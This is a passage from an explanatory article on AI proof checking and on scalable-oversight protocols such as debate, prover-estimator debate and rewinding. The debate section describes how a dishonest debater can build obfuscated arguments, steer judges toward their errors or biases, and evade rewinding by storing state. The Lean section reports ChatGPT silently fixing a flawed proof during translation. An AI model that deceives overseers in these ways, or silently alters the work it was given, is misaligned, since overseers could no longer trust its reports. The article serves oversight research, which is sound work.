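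The proofs and the experts' comments on them were also public, and the system could search the web. Sun discarded and reran any run whose logs showed that the system had come across First Proof material. Another Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got all 21 right when asked only to find flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects that the material may have been in its training data, and the same could be true of the other models.

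The three valid proofs that the system failed all depended on specialist conventions. One concerned subgroups of a semisimple Lie group, a type of continuous symmetry group. Specialists on the problem assume these groups are linear, meaning that matrices can represent them, but the general definition does not require it. The system pointed out the missing assumption and could not verify the proof without it. It accepted the proof after Sun supplied the reference solution and the problem's initial conditions. The other two proofs divided by a matrix's diagonal entries, which practitioners assume are positive but the definition allows to be zero. In all three cases the system was right about the definitions but lacked the intended readers' background, and more computation would not necessarily have supplied it.

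### Rewriting the proof as modules

Instead of examining the author's sentences one by one, a model can first reorganise the proof. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, do this in four stages:

1. A language model rewrites the proof as a series of modules. Each states its premises, its conclusion and its proof in ordinary mathematical language. The model can then compare the result with the original and correct any discrepancies.
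2. The model checks each module separately. It sees the premises and conclusions of the other modules that this one uses, and assumes that those modules are correct. It must also check that their premises hold where the proof uses them.
3. A further call to the model, the calibrator, receives all the objections and a description of how strict to be, and gives a verdict on the proof.
4. The system repeats the process k times and accepts the proof only if every run accepts it.

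Modules can share premises, such as "let S be a vector space" at the start of a section, but they cannot depend on one another circularly. This restriction excludes the circular proofs that an omniscient checker would accept.

The main advantage is that each check involves little text, since language models tend to perform worse as their input gets longer. Barkallah and colleagues prove that the amount of text needed for each check does not grow with the length of the proof if the modules are short and simply organised. Stating the premises also makes some errors easier to see. In one solution to an Olympiad problem, an early proposition showed that a set S could not contain both d and −d. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all the nonzero elements of S had the same sign, which does not follow, since S could be {1, −2}. The checker noticed the difference when the proposition was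 stated next to the lemma's proof.

A module may still cite standard results and leave out obvious steps. If the checker objects to an omission, the calibrator can dismiss the objection as minor. The user sets the level of strictness in words, and that instruction might be a natural place to describe the proof's intended readers. The procedure is less helpful with steps that the model can neither establish nor refute, because each module check returns either an acceptance or a description of an error, with no equivalent of Sun's "open".

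Rewriting a proof can also hide its errors. A model that rewrites variant A may well add the remark that k(k + 1) is even, since this makes a better module. It could repair a real error in the same way, and the checker would then approve a proof that the author never wrote. The comparison with the original is meant to prevent this, but it relies on the same kind of model.

Barkallah and colleagues compared the modular method with asking the same model to find errors directly. On 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems, with GPT-5.4 mini and k = 8, both approaches found around 90% of the incorrect steps, but the modular method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof.

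Research papers were much harder. The researchers collected 100 papers with errors that their authors had later corrected. Even after eight runs, both approaches missed roughly 40% of these known errors, though the modular method did better. Both also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error, some of which may have been real errors that nobody had reported.

They also used 16 proofs from a second round of First Proof, in which referees had identified 24 errors. A single run with the stronger GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors with modules and 54% without them, a difference of about three errors. About three-quarters of the objections were correct in both cases. More runs raised the share of errors found to 71% with modules but barely changed it without them. Without modules, the model evidently missed largely the same errors each time, since a second run would have raised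 the share from 54% to about 79% if the misses had been independent.

### Scoring a solution by its consequences

A checker can also judge a solution without examining its steps, by testing whether the solution helps a model solve related problems. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a model a hard question and a proposed solution, then ask it to answer similar questions whose answers are known. They score the solution by the model's average accuracy on those questions over repeated attempts.

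Suppose the related question is to find the largest power of 2 that divides n⁴ − 1 for every odd n. This equals (n² − 1)(n² + 1), and n² + 1 is even but never a multiple of 4. A model that relies on the correct proof, which shows that 8 divides n² − 1, will get 8 × 2 = 16, while one that relies on variant C will get 32. The correct answer is 16, since n = 3 gives 80, which is not divisible by 32. The false conclusion therefore lowers variant C's score even if the model never detects the bad step.

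Son and colleagues tested the method on 70 research-level problems, using 122 variants of them as the related questions. Each problem had an expert's solution and nine AI-written ones, some correct and some not. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the highest-ranked solution was correct 76.3% of the time, compared with 67.2% when the same model graded the solutions directly. Direct grading used 64 attempts per solution to make the amount of computation comparable. The probability that a correct solution outranked an incorrect one rose from 71.4% to 79.6%. The gain depended on the model, and for Qwen3-235B this probability rose only from 69.5% to 71.4%.

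Under this method, an obvious omission doesn't lower a proof's score if the model can manage without the missing lines. Even a high score doesn't verify any step of the proof. A flawed proof may contain the right idea and help the model as much as a correct one, so the score provides the same kind of support as abduction in Viteri and DeDeo's simulated readers. The method also needs someone to write related questions with known answers. Son and colleagues paid about $600 for each package of a problem, its variants and their solutions. The method seems best suited to choosing which of many attempts an expert should read first.

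### Translation into Lean

All these procedures rely on a language model's judgement of whether an inference is valid. Lean instead checks every inference mechanically, but it requires the theorem and its proof to be written in its formal language. Autoformalisation is the use of an AI system to translate them into that language.

Even an obvious step needs a proof in Lean. If Lean's automation can't fill the gap, the translator has to write the missing lines. A translator who can't do so can write "sorry", a keyword that makes Lean accept the step without proof and issue a warning. The result is then conditional on that step. A finished proof must contain no "sorry" and no additional axioms.

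Lean cannot check whether the formal theorem means the same as the informal one. Suppose a translator adds the assumption that n leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8. Then n = 8m + 1 for some m, so n² − 1 = 16m(4m + 1), and Lean can correctly certify variant C's conclusion that 16 divides n² − 1, but only for the theorem with the added assumption. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (Le Duc and Liberti, 2025) describes a protocol in which Lean checks the proof and a person checks that its premises and conclusion match the informal statement. The person has much less to read than when refereeing the whole proof, although the definitions behind the statement can be long.

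A Lean proof may differ from the original proof even if both prove the same statement. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT corrected the factorisation without saying so and returned a valid proof, which Lean accepted.

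Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written proof and the Lean code in a much more important case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. It concerns whether solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof. Lemma 8.6 of the paper bounds a function's derivatives by using four further derivatives of another function, but the closest result in the Lean code is weaker because it needs five. A later estimate in the Lean code also has a different bound and argument from the one in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code verifies the theorem but that the written proof still needs ordinary peer review, though they do not claim it is wrong.

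According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI said its models might have found two distinct proofs.

A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the paper's argument, as long as the formal statement is faithful to the theorem. An examiner or editor also needs the formal proof to match the paper's, because a powerful enough translator could turn even variant B into a complete Lean proof.

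Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can guarantee a faithful translation, because resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is in general harder than the halting problem, the undecidable problem of determining whether a program will ever stop. Their claim covers all possible texts, so it doesn't settle how well people and models can compare a particular lemma with its translation. The researchers found the mismatch in Lemma 8.6 through such a comparison, with ChatGPT's help. *Unit* (2026) proposes to make this easier by giving each notion in the written proof one formal definition and each lemma or step one formal counterpart. A person would still have to judge whether the written and formal versions correspond.

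### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 groups of related results, which came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, had a Lean certificate for each result, but the October collection was only partly formalised. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

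On 7 October, a day after releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

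These 17 manuscripts are about 2.4% of the release, but that percentage is not an error rate, because it depends on how many of the others anyone has read closely. After the withdrawals, Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave the same figure on 29 November.

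The most urgent task for the formalised results is to check that the formal statements match the theorems in the manuscripts. The other results need a full check, and some are hard to read. Infobae reports that a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee could not understand a manuscript about one of his favourite problems. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the proofs without Lean verification. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, which OpenAI consulted about the release, has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

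Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would show how often the model succeeds. To estimate a starting probability that an unchecked manuscript is correct, a reader would also need to know how often the model's apparent successes turn out to be wrong.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of another Millennium Prize problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics. OpenAI withheld the proof until experts could check it. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists has the 1,147-page proof and wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it.

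## Judging arguments from a more capable system

The five physicists examining OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof have to judge an argument from a system that can write proofs much faster than they can read them. Checkers in this position can get help from a second system about as capable as the one that wrote the argument. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to do this called debate, in which one system makes a claim, another disputes it, and a judge with far less computing power examines only the part on which they still disagree.

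### Twenty rounds for a million steps

Suppose a proof has about a million steps, and that at any point a short record can list everything established so far that later steps will need. The author claims that the final record contains the theorem, and the challenger denies that the steps lead there. They proceed as follows:

1. The author states what the record contains halfway through.
2. The challenger picks the half that it says contains an error.
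3. They repeat this with the chosen half, then with half of that, and so on.
4. When a single step remains, the judge checks it.

Twenty rounds are enough, since 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. If the author's final record is wrong, at least one half contains an error, whatever midpoint the author gives, because two correct halves would make the whole correct. A challenger who always picks a faulty half therefore ends at a faulty step. If the proof is correct and the author gives the true midpoints, every step the challenger can reach is correct. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) use this procedure to prove the first theorem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*.

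The challenger must be able to tell which half is faulty. For a mechanical computation, it can rerun all million steps and compare its record with the author's at each midpoint. If the two agree, the error is in the second half. The challenger does a million steps of work so that the judge has to check only one. If the challenger guesses at each midpoint instead, its chance of reaching a single faulty step is about one in a million, no better than if the judge had picked a step at random.

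The judge must also judge the last step correctly. A judge who misjudges 5% of all steps may get far more than 5% of debates wrong, because a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards those steps.

In a debate, a gap matters only if the challenger disputes it. If the challenger disputes the last step of variant A, the author can reply that one of k and k + 1 is even. For variant B, the author would have to supply missing lines wherever the challenger asked for them, which requires having a proof. The verdict therefore depends on both the written argument and what the author can add when challenged.

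### Errors that nobody can locate

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), describe experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, a long argument that a few faulty steps are enough to ruin. Both debaters know its conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the faulty steps are.

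They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, without revealing its factors. Suppose a dishonest author claims that it is prime, arguing that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, and a challenger who could always identify a false one could factor the number by repeatedly halving the range of possible factors. The smallest prime factor is less than 2¹⁰²⁴, so about 1,024 rounds would leave one candidate, which the judge could check with a single division. That is manageable for the judge, but no known method lets the challenger choose the right half in a reasonable time.

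This problem does not arise in the original theorem about debate, because the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so the challenger can factor the number, pick the right half every time and win. If we limit both debaters to polynomial time, they can still run the quick test, so both know that the argument contains an error. But the challenger now has to guess in each round, so it almost always ends at a true claim and the dishonest author wins.

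The judge can't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments by ruling against any author whose opponent insists there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest challenger can say the same about a long, correct proof. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument in which nearly every checked step is right. The judge will therefore accept obfuscated arguments if it trusts the author and reject correct ones if it trusts the challenger.

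In the factoring example, the honest side could reply that an error in the proof behind the quick test would be much easier to find than a factor, so the failure to find an error is evidence that the proof is sound. For this reason, Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate in practice. They worry more about the physics questions, because they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they studied and saw no easy way to tell these arguments from honest ones. The honest arguments were also long. Two of them contained around 30 claims each when less than half written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim to favour the honest debater.

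The dishonest debater can build a flawed argument without knowing where the error is, because the error enters by chance. The debater starts with an answer to defend and looks for a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. They use this claim to support the answer, then defend the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, they are either defending something true or have collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

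Barnes and Christiano conclude that a checker can trust a large argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw if the argument were wrong. The argument must be either small relative to the available computation or so robust that only many flaws could overturn it. Later protocols rely on one of these conditions.

### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate relies on the argument being short enough to write out. The author gives every step in a form that a person could check, the challenger checks them all and names one that is wrong, and the judge examines only that step. The judge can also question separate copies of a debater that have not seen the rest of the debate, which makes it hard for a dishonest author to change its claims as the debate goes on.

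Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest side always wins if the judge's answers are consistent and correct. The honest side needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument. The challenger can check every written step, which prevents obfuscation. To defend the false claim about RSA-2048, the author would have to write out a check of every possible factor, which would be far too long.

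*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an honest argument can also be too long to produce in a form people could check, even if the model reached its answer by a short computation. For example, if the length of the human version grows with the cube of the model's, a computation that takes the model 10,000 steps becomes an argument of 10¹² steps.

A further theorem covers steps on which people disagree. Suppose a model reviews studies of caffeine and learning, and estimates that 3/4 of raters would find a serious flaw in one of them. If the challenger disputes the estimate, the judge checks it against a sample of raters. The number of judgements needed grows with K², where K measures how much small shifts in people's opinions can change the final answer. In a proof where every step must hold, small doubts about T steps add up, so K is close to T and the method requires more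 judgements than reading the whole proof would. The published constants are also impractical, since even K = 1 requires about 20 million samples at the disputed step.

### Estimating where the error might be

Prover-estimator debate, which the same three researchers introduced in 2025, relies on robustness and does not require the challenger to find the error. The prover answers a question and splits the answer into q subclaims. The estimator assigns probabilities to them, including how likely they are to be true or false together. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, says whether the probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. After d rounds, a human judge settles what remains. If the prover got the direction right, its reward increases with the size of the estimator's error.

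Suppose the prover divides the possible smallest factors of RSA-2048 into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The estimator replies that exactly one of these claims is false and gives each a 10% chance of being the false one. The claim the prover selects is probably true, in which case the estimator was off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover divides the selected range into ten again in the next round, the error is about one point. A prover that also can't find the false claim therefore gains almost nothing, and the estimator can still say that RSA-2048 is not prime.

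Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, prove two guarantees:

- An honest prover earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average against any estimator, if it can answer every subclaim that comes up and its way of splitting the question is ρ-stable.
- For every prover there is an estimator that limits the prover's average earnings to roughly 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions it answers correctly. This holds even if the prover's argument is unstable or obfuscated.

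When a prover must commit to its strategy first and the estimator then responds as well as it can, the prover does best by answering almost all questions correctly. This guarantee holds on average over questions, so it does not cover any particular one.

The estimator may need more computation than the prover, by a factor that includes q × 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims. For ten subclaims this is about ten billion, so q has to be small. The theorem shows only that a good estimator exists. The proof constructs one by a procedure that needs the true answers at every stage, so in practice training would have to find it some other way.

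Stability limits how much errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. Suppose each subclaim's answer has at most probability ε of being wrong. The split is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has at most probability ρε of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. For example, suppose two-thirds of studies support a drug and the conclusion is that a majority do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ = 4. If the conclusion needs all q subclaims, one error is enough to overturn it, so ρ = q.

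Stability therefore excludes arguments that depend on every one of many steps, as most mathematical proofs do. An estimator could give each of ten true subclaims a 10% chance of being false, as it did with the false claims about factors. The honest prover would gain little by objecting, so the protocol would wrongly reject a correct argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for the others.

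The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later joined as coauthors, found and corrected the error.

### When honesty is the best strategy

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. The author splits a claim into subclaims and gives an answer to each. The challenger uses the same measure ρ to compute how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in these answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, the author loses at once. Otherwise the challenger picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

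Suppose the author claims that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, when most do not. At least 17 of the 66 claims must be false, so a randomly chosen claim has at least a 17/66 chance (about 26%) of being false. Eleven independent draws would find a false claim at least 96% of the time. If the author had claimed only 50 supporting papers, a single false claim could change the result, and the challenger might have to check all 50. The protocol lets the challenger object to such an argument instead of checking every claim.

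If an argument has d levels, each debate exposes a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, so the number of debates needed grows with ρᵈ.

| Argument | Subclaims per level | Levels | Pieces in full | ρ | ρᵈ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99 sources, with 66 in favour at every level | 99 | 3 | 970,299 | Just under 4 | Under 64 |
| Proof that needs every step, split in half each time | 2 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 2 | 1,048,576 |

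For the proof, sampling saves nothing over checking every step. The twenty-round procedure is faster only because its challenger knows which half to choose.

For arguments within the limit, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other side does. An honest author who can find a suitable way to split the claim always wins. Over enough debates, an honest challenger almost certainly exposes any wrong answer. This holds for each question separately. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, the estimator's winning strategy depends on what the prover does.

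Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions. The number of questions must grow with ρᵈ, including questions that the challenger answers by predicting what a person would say. This limit also applies to doubly-efficient debate, because its challenger goes through every step even though the human judge sees only one.

The limit doesn't apply when a computer can read the rules for checking a step, as it can for formal proofs. By the PCP theorem, an author can encode a formal proof so that a checker learns something useful about its correctness by reading three randomly chosen bits. No such encoding works in general if the steps depend on human judgement.

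### Rewinding a single system

Debate assumes that one of the two systems is honest. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) does not need this assumption. Its checker questions a single model whose state it can save and restore. The model first works out a long list of answers without sending it, and the checker saves the model's state. The checker asks for one entry, restores the saved state, and asks for another. Restoring the state erases the first question, so the model cannot adjust its second answer to fit, and the list is as fixed as if the model had written it down. The guarantee fails if the model can store information outside the state that the checker restores.

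Their theorem covers computations whose result would not change even if a fraction ε of the underlying judgements did, so a false result requires more than that fraction of the answers to be false. If ε is 10%, eleven random checks miss every false answer with probability at most 0.9¹¹, about 0.31. The full protocol also tests whether the answers lead to the claimed result. A dishonest model, however powerful, can pass with probability at most 1/3, and repetition lowers this further. The number of human judgements grows with 1/ε, so a million-step proof that needs every step would again take about a million.

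Even when a debate ends in a correct verdict, a debater's choice of what to report can also convey information unrelated to the question. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater can keep winning while this happens. Another open problem is how debaters can learn what will convince a judge whose decision rule they do not know. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) begins to address this problem.

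### Experiments with human and model judges

Guan and colleagues tested rewinding on computations that consulted a small program for recognising handwritten digits, which stood in for human judgement. The checker needed a median of about 76 consultations, even for a computation that made 67 million, and had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. Checking was faster than repeating the computation only when the computation made more than about seven million consultations. The experiment did not test the method on arguments in words.

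Other researchers have language models argue in ordinary text. According to Li and colleagues, earlier experiments gave some evidence that debate helps certain weaker models judge the outputs of other models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also supports debate when the judges are weaker than the debaters. However, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found a benefit only for human judges. In its debates, each model had to defend an assigned statement for three rounds and could not concede.

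Human judges have cognitive biases that a debater may try to exploit. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested this with debates about who had committed a crime. In some debates the side arguing for the real culprit exploited a bias, and in others its opponent did. Six language models also acted as simulated judges.

These experiments don't test the theorems, because their judges choose a winner after the whole debate, while the theorems' protocols narrow the dispute until the judge has only a small question to answer. A poor result in free-text debate may therefore come from persuasive writing that a stricter protocol would keep from the judge, and a good result doesn't show that debaters can locate errors in long proofs.

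Developers already use something similar to debate when training models to write proofs. Li and colleagues cite DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. A different approach is to train the more capable model to write for a weaker checker. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues repeatedly trained models to produce solutions that a small model could evaluate. However, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that this training aims at reasoning that is easy to follow rather than at true conclusions.

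## Measuring how well an AI system checks proofs

The omniscient and bounded models predict different results when someone changes a proof or gives the checker more time. In the table below, the bounded checker has sound rules and a limit of n steps per line.

| Change or test | Omniscient checker | Bounded checker |
|---|---|---|
| The author deletes a true intermediate line | Gives the same verdict | Rejects the proof if the gap is now wider than n steps |
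| The checker gets a larger budget | Gives the same verdict | Rejects fewer valid proofs |
| The checker also sees a reference solution | Gives the same verdict | Rejects fewer valid proofs, because the solution may contain the missing lines |
| Someone rewords the proof or asks for a second verdict | Gives the same verdict | May change its verdict |
| A line does not follow | Rejects it | Rejects it |
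| The only line is a hard theorem, as in variant B | Accepts it | Rejects it unless n is enormous |

Rewording can affect a bounded checker because its rules apply to the form of a statement. Repetition can also affect it if its search involves random choices. Both checkers are sound, so neither accepts a line that does not follow.

### Error rates on difficult proofs

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 888 proofs that language models wrote for university-level problems. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the errors in each proof. Eleven models then judged the proofs, and the researchers averaged four runs of each model. The table gives the results for seven of them. The endings "high" and "xhigh" show how much reasoning OpenAI's GPT-5.5 does before it answers.

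| Checker | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5-high | 78.4% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% |

These proofs were harder to judge than a random sample, because Kong and colleagues kept plausible proofs that a smaller model had judged several times with varying verdicts. The models would probably do better on an ordinary batch, which would include some obviously correct and some obviously incorrect proofs.

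Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, accepts most of the invalid proofs, whereas GPT-5.5-xhigh makes both kinds of error at similar rates. This may be mostly because Claude is less strict. Suppose a checker gives each proof a score for soundness and accepts the proof if the score is above some threshold. If the scores of valid and invalid proofs follow two bell curves of equal width, the published rates determine how far apart the curves are. The distance is about 1.4 standard deviations for GPT-5.5-xhigh and 1.5 for Claude Opus 4.8. It is also 1.4 for gpt-oss-120b, which is far worse at writing proofs, but only 0.8 for GPT-5.2. These estimates depend on the assumed curves, and the real ones may have different shapes. They suggest that GPT-5.5-xhigh and Claude Opus 4.8 distinguish valid from invalid proofs about equally well, but that Claude has a lower threshold for accepting them.

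GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.2 on both valid and invalid proofs, so it did not improve just by becoming stricter or more lenient. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the published results discussed here, and later models may have different error rates.

An omniscient checker would not get a perfect score on this test. One problem is to prove that, among all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. The model's proof shows that a shortest curve would have to be a circle, and concludes that the circle is shortest. It never shows that a shortest curve exists, which the experts called a fatal error. The same reasoning would "prove" that 1 is the largest positive whole number, since any other positive whole number n is smaller than n², so if there is a largest one, it must be 1. But the theorem about circles is true,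 so the premises entail it and an omniscient checker would accept the step, whereas the experts were judging whether the proof had shown its conclusion.

The experts also marked recoverable errors, such as a slip in notation or a small missing justification. The benchmark counts a proof as correct only if it has no errors of either kind. Passing a proof with one small omission can therefore count as a false acceptance, even if many mathematicians would also have passed it. Some of Claude Opus 4.8's apparent leniency may come from cases like this.

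### Larger budgets and extra help

GPT-5.5 rejected valid proofs at almost the same rate at the "high" and "xhigh" reasoning settings, which suggests that the amount of reasoning was not the main limit on how well it checked them. The extra reasoning did help it write proofs, raising its score on undergraduate problems from 53.3% to 64.5%.

Kong and colleagues examined 95 valid proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh had rejected and attributed 94 of the rejections to excessive strictness. The model often treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless choices of notation as real errors. If a checker can fill a gap but rejects the proof because the author left it open, a larger budget will not change its verdict. The checker was instructed to judge conservatively when a step was plausible but under-justified, which may have encouraged this strictness.

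*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared two frontier models with four smaller open ones on Olympiad-level proofs. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of valid proofs accepted and the share of invalid proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, the smaller models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the frontier models, but the two groups' average rates of rejecting valid proofs differed by only 1.1 points. If we treat a smaller model as a checker with a smaller budget, the bounded model of reasoning predicts the opposite pattern. A sound checker with little budget should reject many valid proofs and accept no flawed ones.

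The bounded model better predicts the effect of extra information. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors, such as applying a lemma without justification. Two experts graded each of the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which equals 1 when two graders always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. It penalises each disagreement in proportion to the square of its size.

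The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. Without a reference solution, no model's agreement with the experts exceeded 0.53. A reference solution and marking scheme raised the models' agreement by 0.06 on average, but agreement stayed below 0.70 under the standard grading methods. Some small models did worse with them because they could not follow the reference solution. The sample is small, and the problems and their solutions had been public for over a year, so some models may have seen them in training.

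An omniscient checker would gain nothing from a reference solution. A marking scheme also shows the graders' standard, so the improvement might come from learning that standard as well as from seeing missing steps. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, tested reference solutions and marking schemes separately on 435 solutions to competition problems. The table shows how far the grades of o3, an OpenAI model, were from the experts' grades on average, on the same 0 to 7 scale.

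| Material given to o3 | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| Problem and solution only | 1.68 |
| With a reference solution | 1.33 |
| With a marking scheme | 1.07 |
| With both | 0.96 |

The marking scheme helped more than the reference solution. It lists the key steps, so it also conveys some of the mathematics. But o3's grades became less accurate when Ma and colleagues replaced the experts' marking scheme with a different one for the same problem. So at least part of a checker's error seems to come from not knowing which standard to apply.

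Having a reference solution and a marking scheme made the most difference for bad proofs. Without either, o3 overscored proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. One would expect a bounded checker to give too few points to a proof it couldn't follow.

### Wider gaps

The most direct test of the two models would be to delete more and more lines from the same proof and see when the checker changes its verdict, but none of these studies does this. The closest evidence in *AdvancedMathBench* comes from 91 proofs of doctoral-level problems. GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted 53% of the valid proofs in this group and 79% of those in the full set. The bounded model predicts this drop if authors leave wider gaps in proofs of harder problems. But Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs in both sets. The proofs of harder problems may simply have contained more omissions for GPT-5.5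 to object to.

Among the eleven models, those better at proving these doctoral-level theorems were also better at catching invalid proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.78. They were not better at accepting valid proofs, where the correlation was −0.49, which could be chance with so few models. If proving ability mainly helped a checker fill gaps, the better provers should have accepted more valid proofs.

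Two other benchmarks test whether models can supply what a proof leaves out. *ProofGap* (2026) is based on 3,015 exercises from a Russian textbook of mathematical analysis and their Chinese solutions. Such solutions often leave conditions unstated, for example that a divisor is not zero or that a series converges. The benchmark turns these conditions into separate tasks.

The *ProofGrid* benchmark requires models to write, check and fill gaps in formal proofs in propositional logic and equations. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) reports results for 24 models. A program checks every answer, so the results do not depend on a grader's idea of what is obvious. The strongest models do well on several basic tasks but are far from solving the hardest ones, including some that require building a proof from many low-level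 steps. Models are also often overconfident when filling gaps in chains of equations. These limits are consistent with bounded reasoning, though being able to fill a gap is different from judging whether an author may leave it.

### Different wording and repeated verdicts

Small changes to the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. Naik and colleagues gave each checker three sets of instructions for the same task. The strictest set required step-by-step evaluation and reduced GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by as much as 27.3%, mainly because the model rejected more valid proofs. This result does not settle whether the checker's reasoning is bounded, because stricter instructions may reasonably change how much an author has to write out, even if the checker is logically omniscient.

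Rewriting the argument is a better test. In *Are you Talking Logic to Me?*, Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026) translated the same logic problems into several notations and trained a small model, Flan-T5-large, separately on each one. On a scale where 1 is best, the model scored 0.69 in English but 0.28 in standard first-order logic notation. A logically omniscient checker would score the same in both. But the model is old, the test had only 61 problems, and the model had probably seen far more English than logical notation before this training.

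A checker can also give different verdicts on the same proof. Naik and colleagues had each checker judge each proof three times with the same instructions and counted how often all three verdicts agreed. Smaller models were up to 25% less consistent than frontier models, and more reasoning made all the models more consistent. These results fit a bounded checker whose search is partly random and succeeds more reliably with a larger budget.

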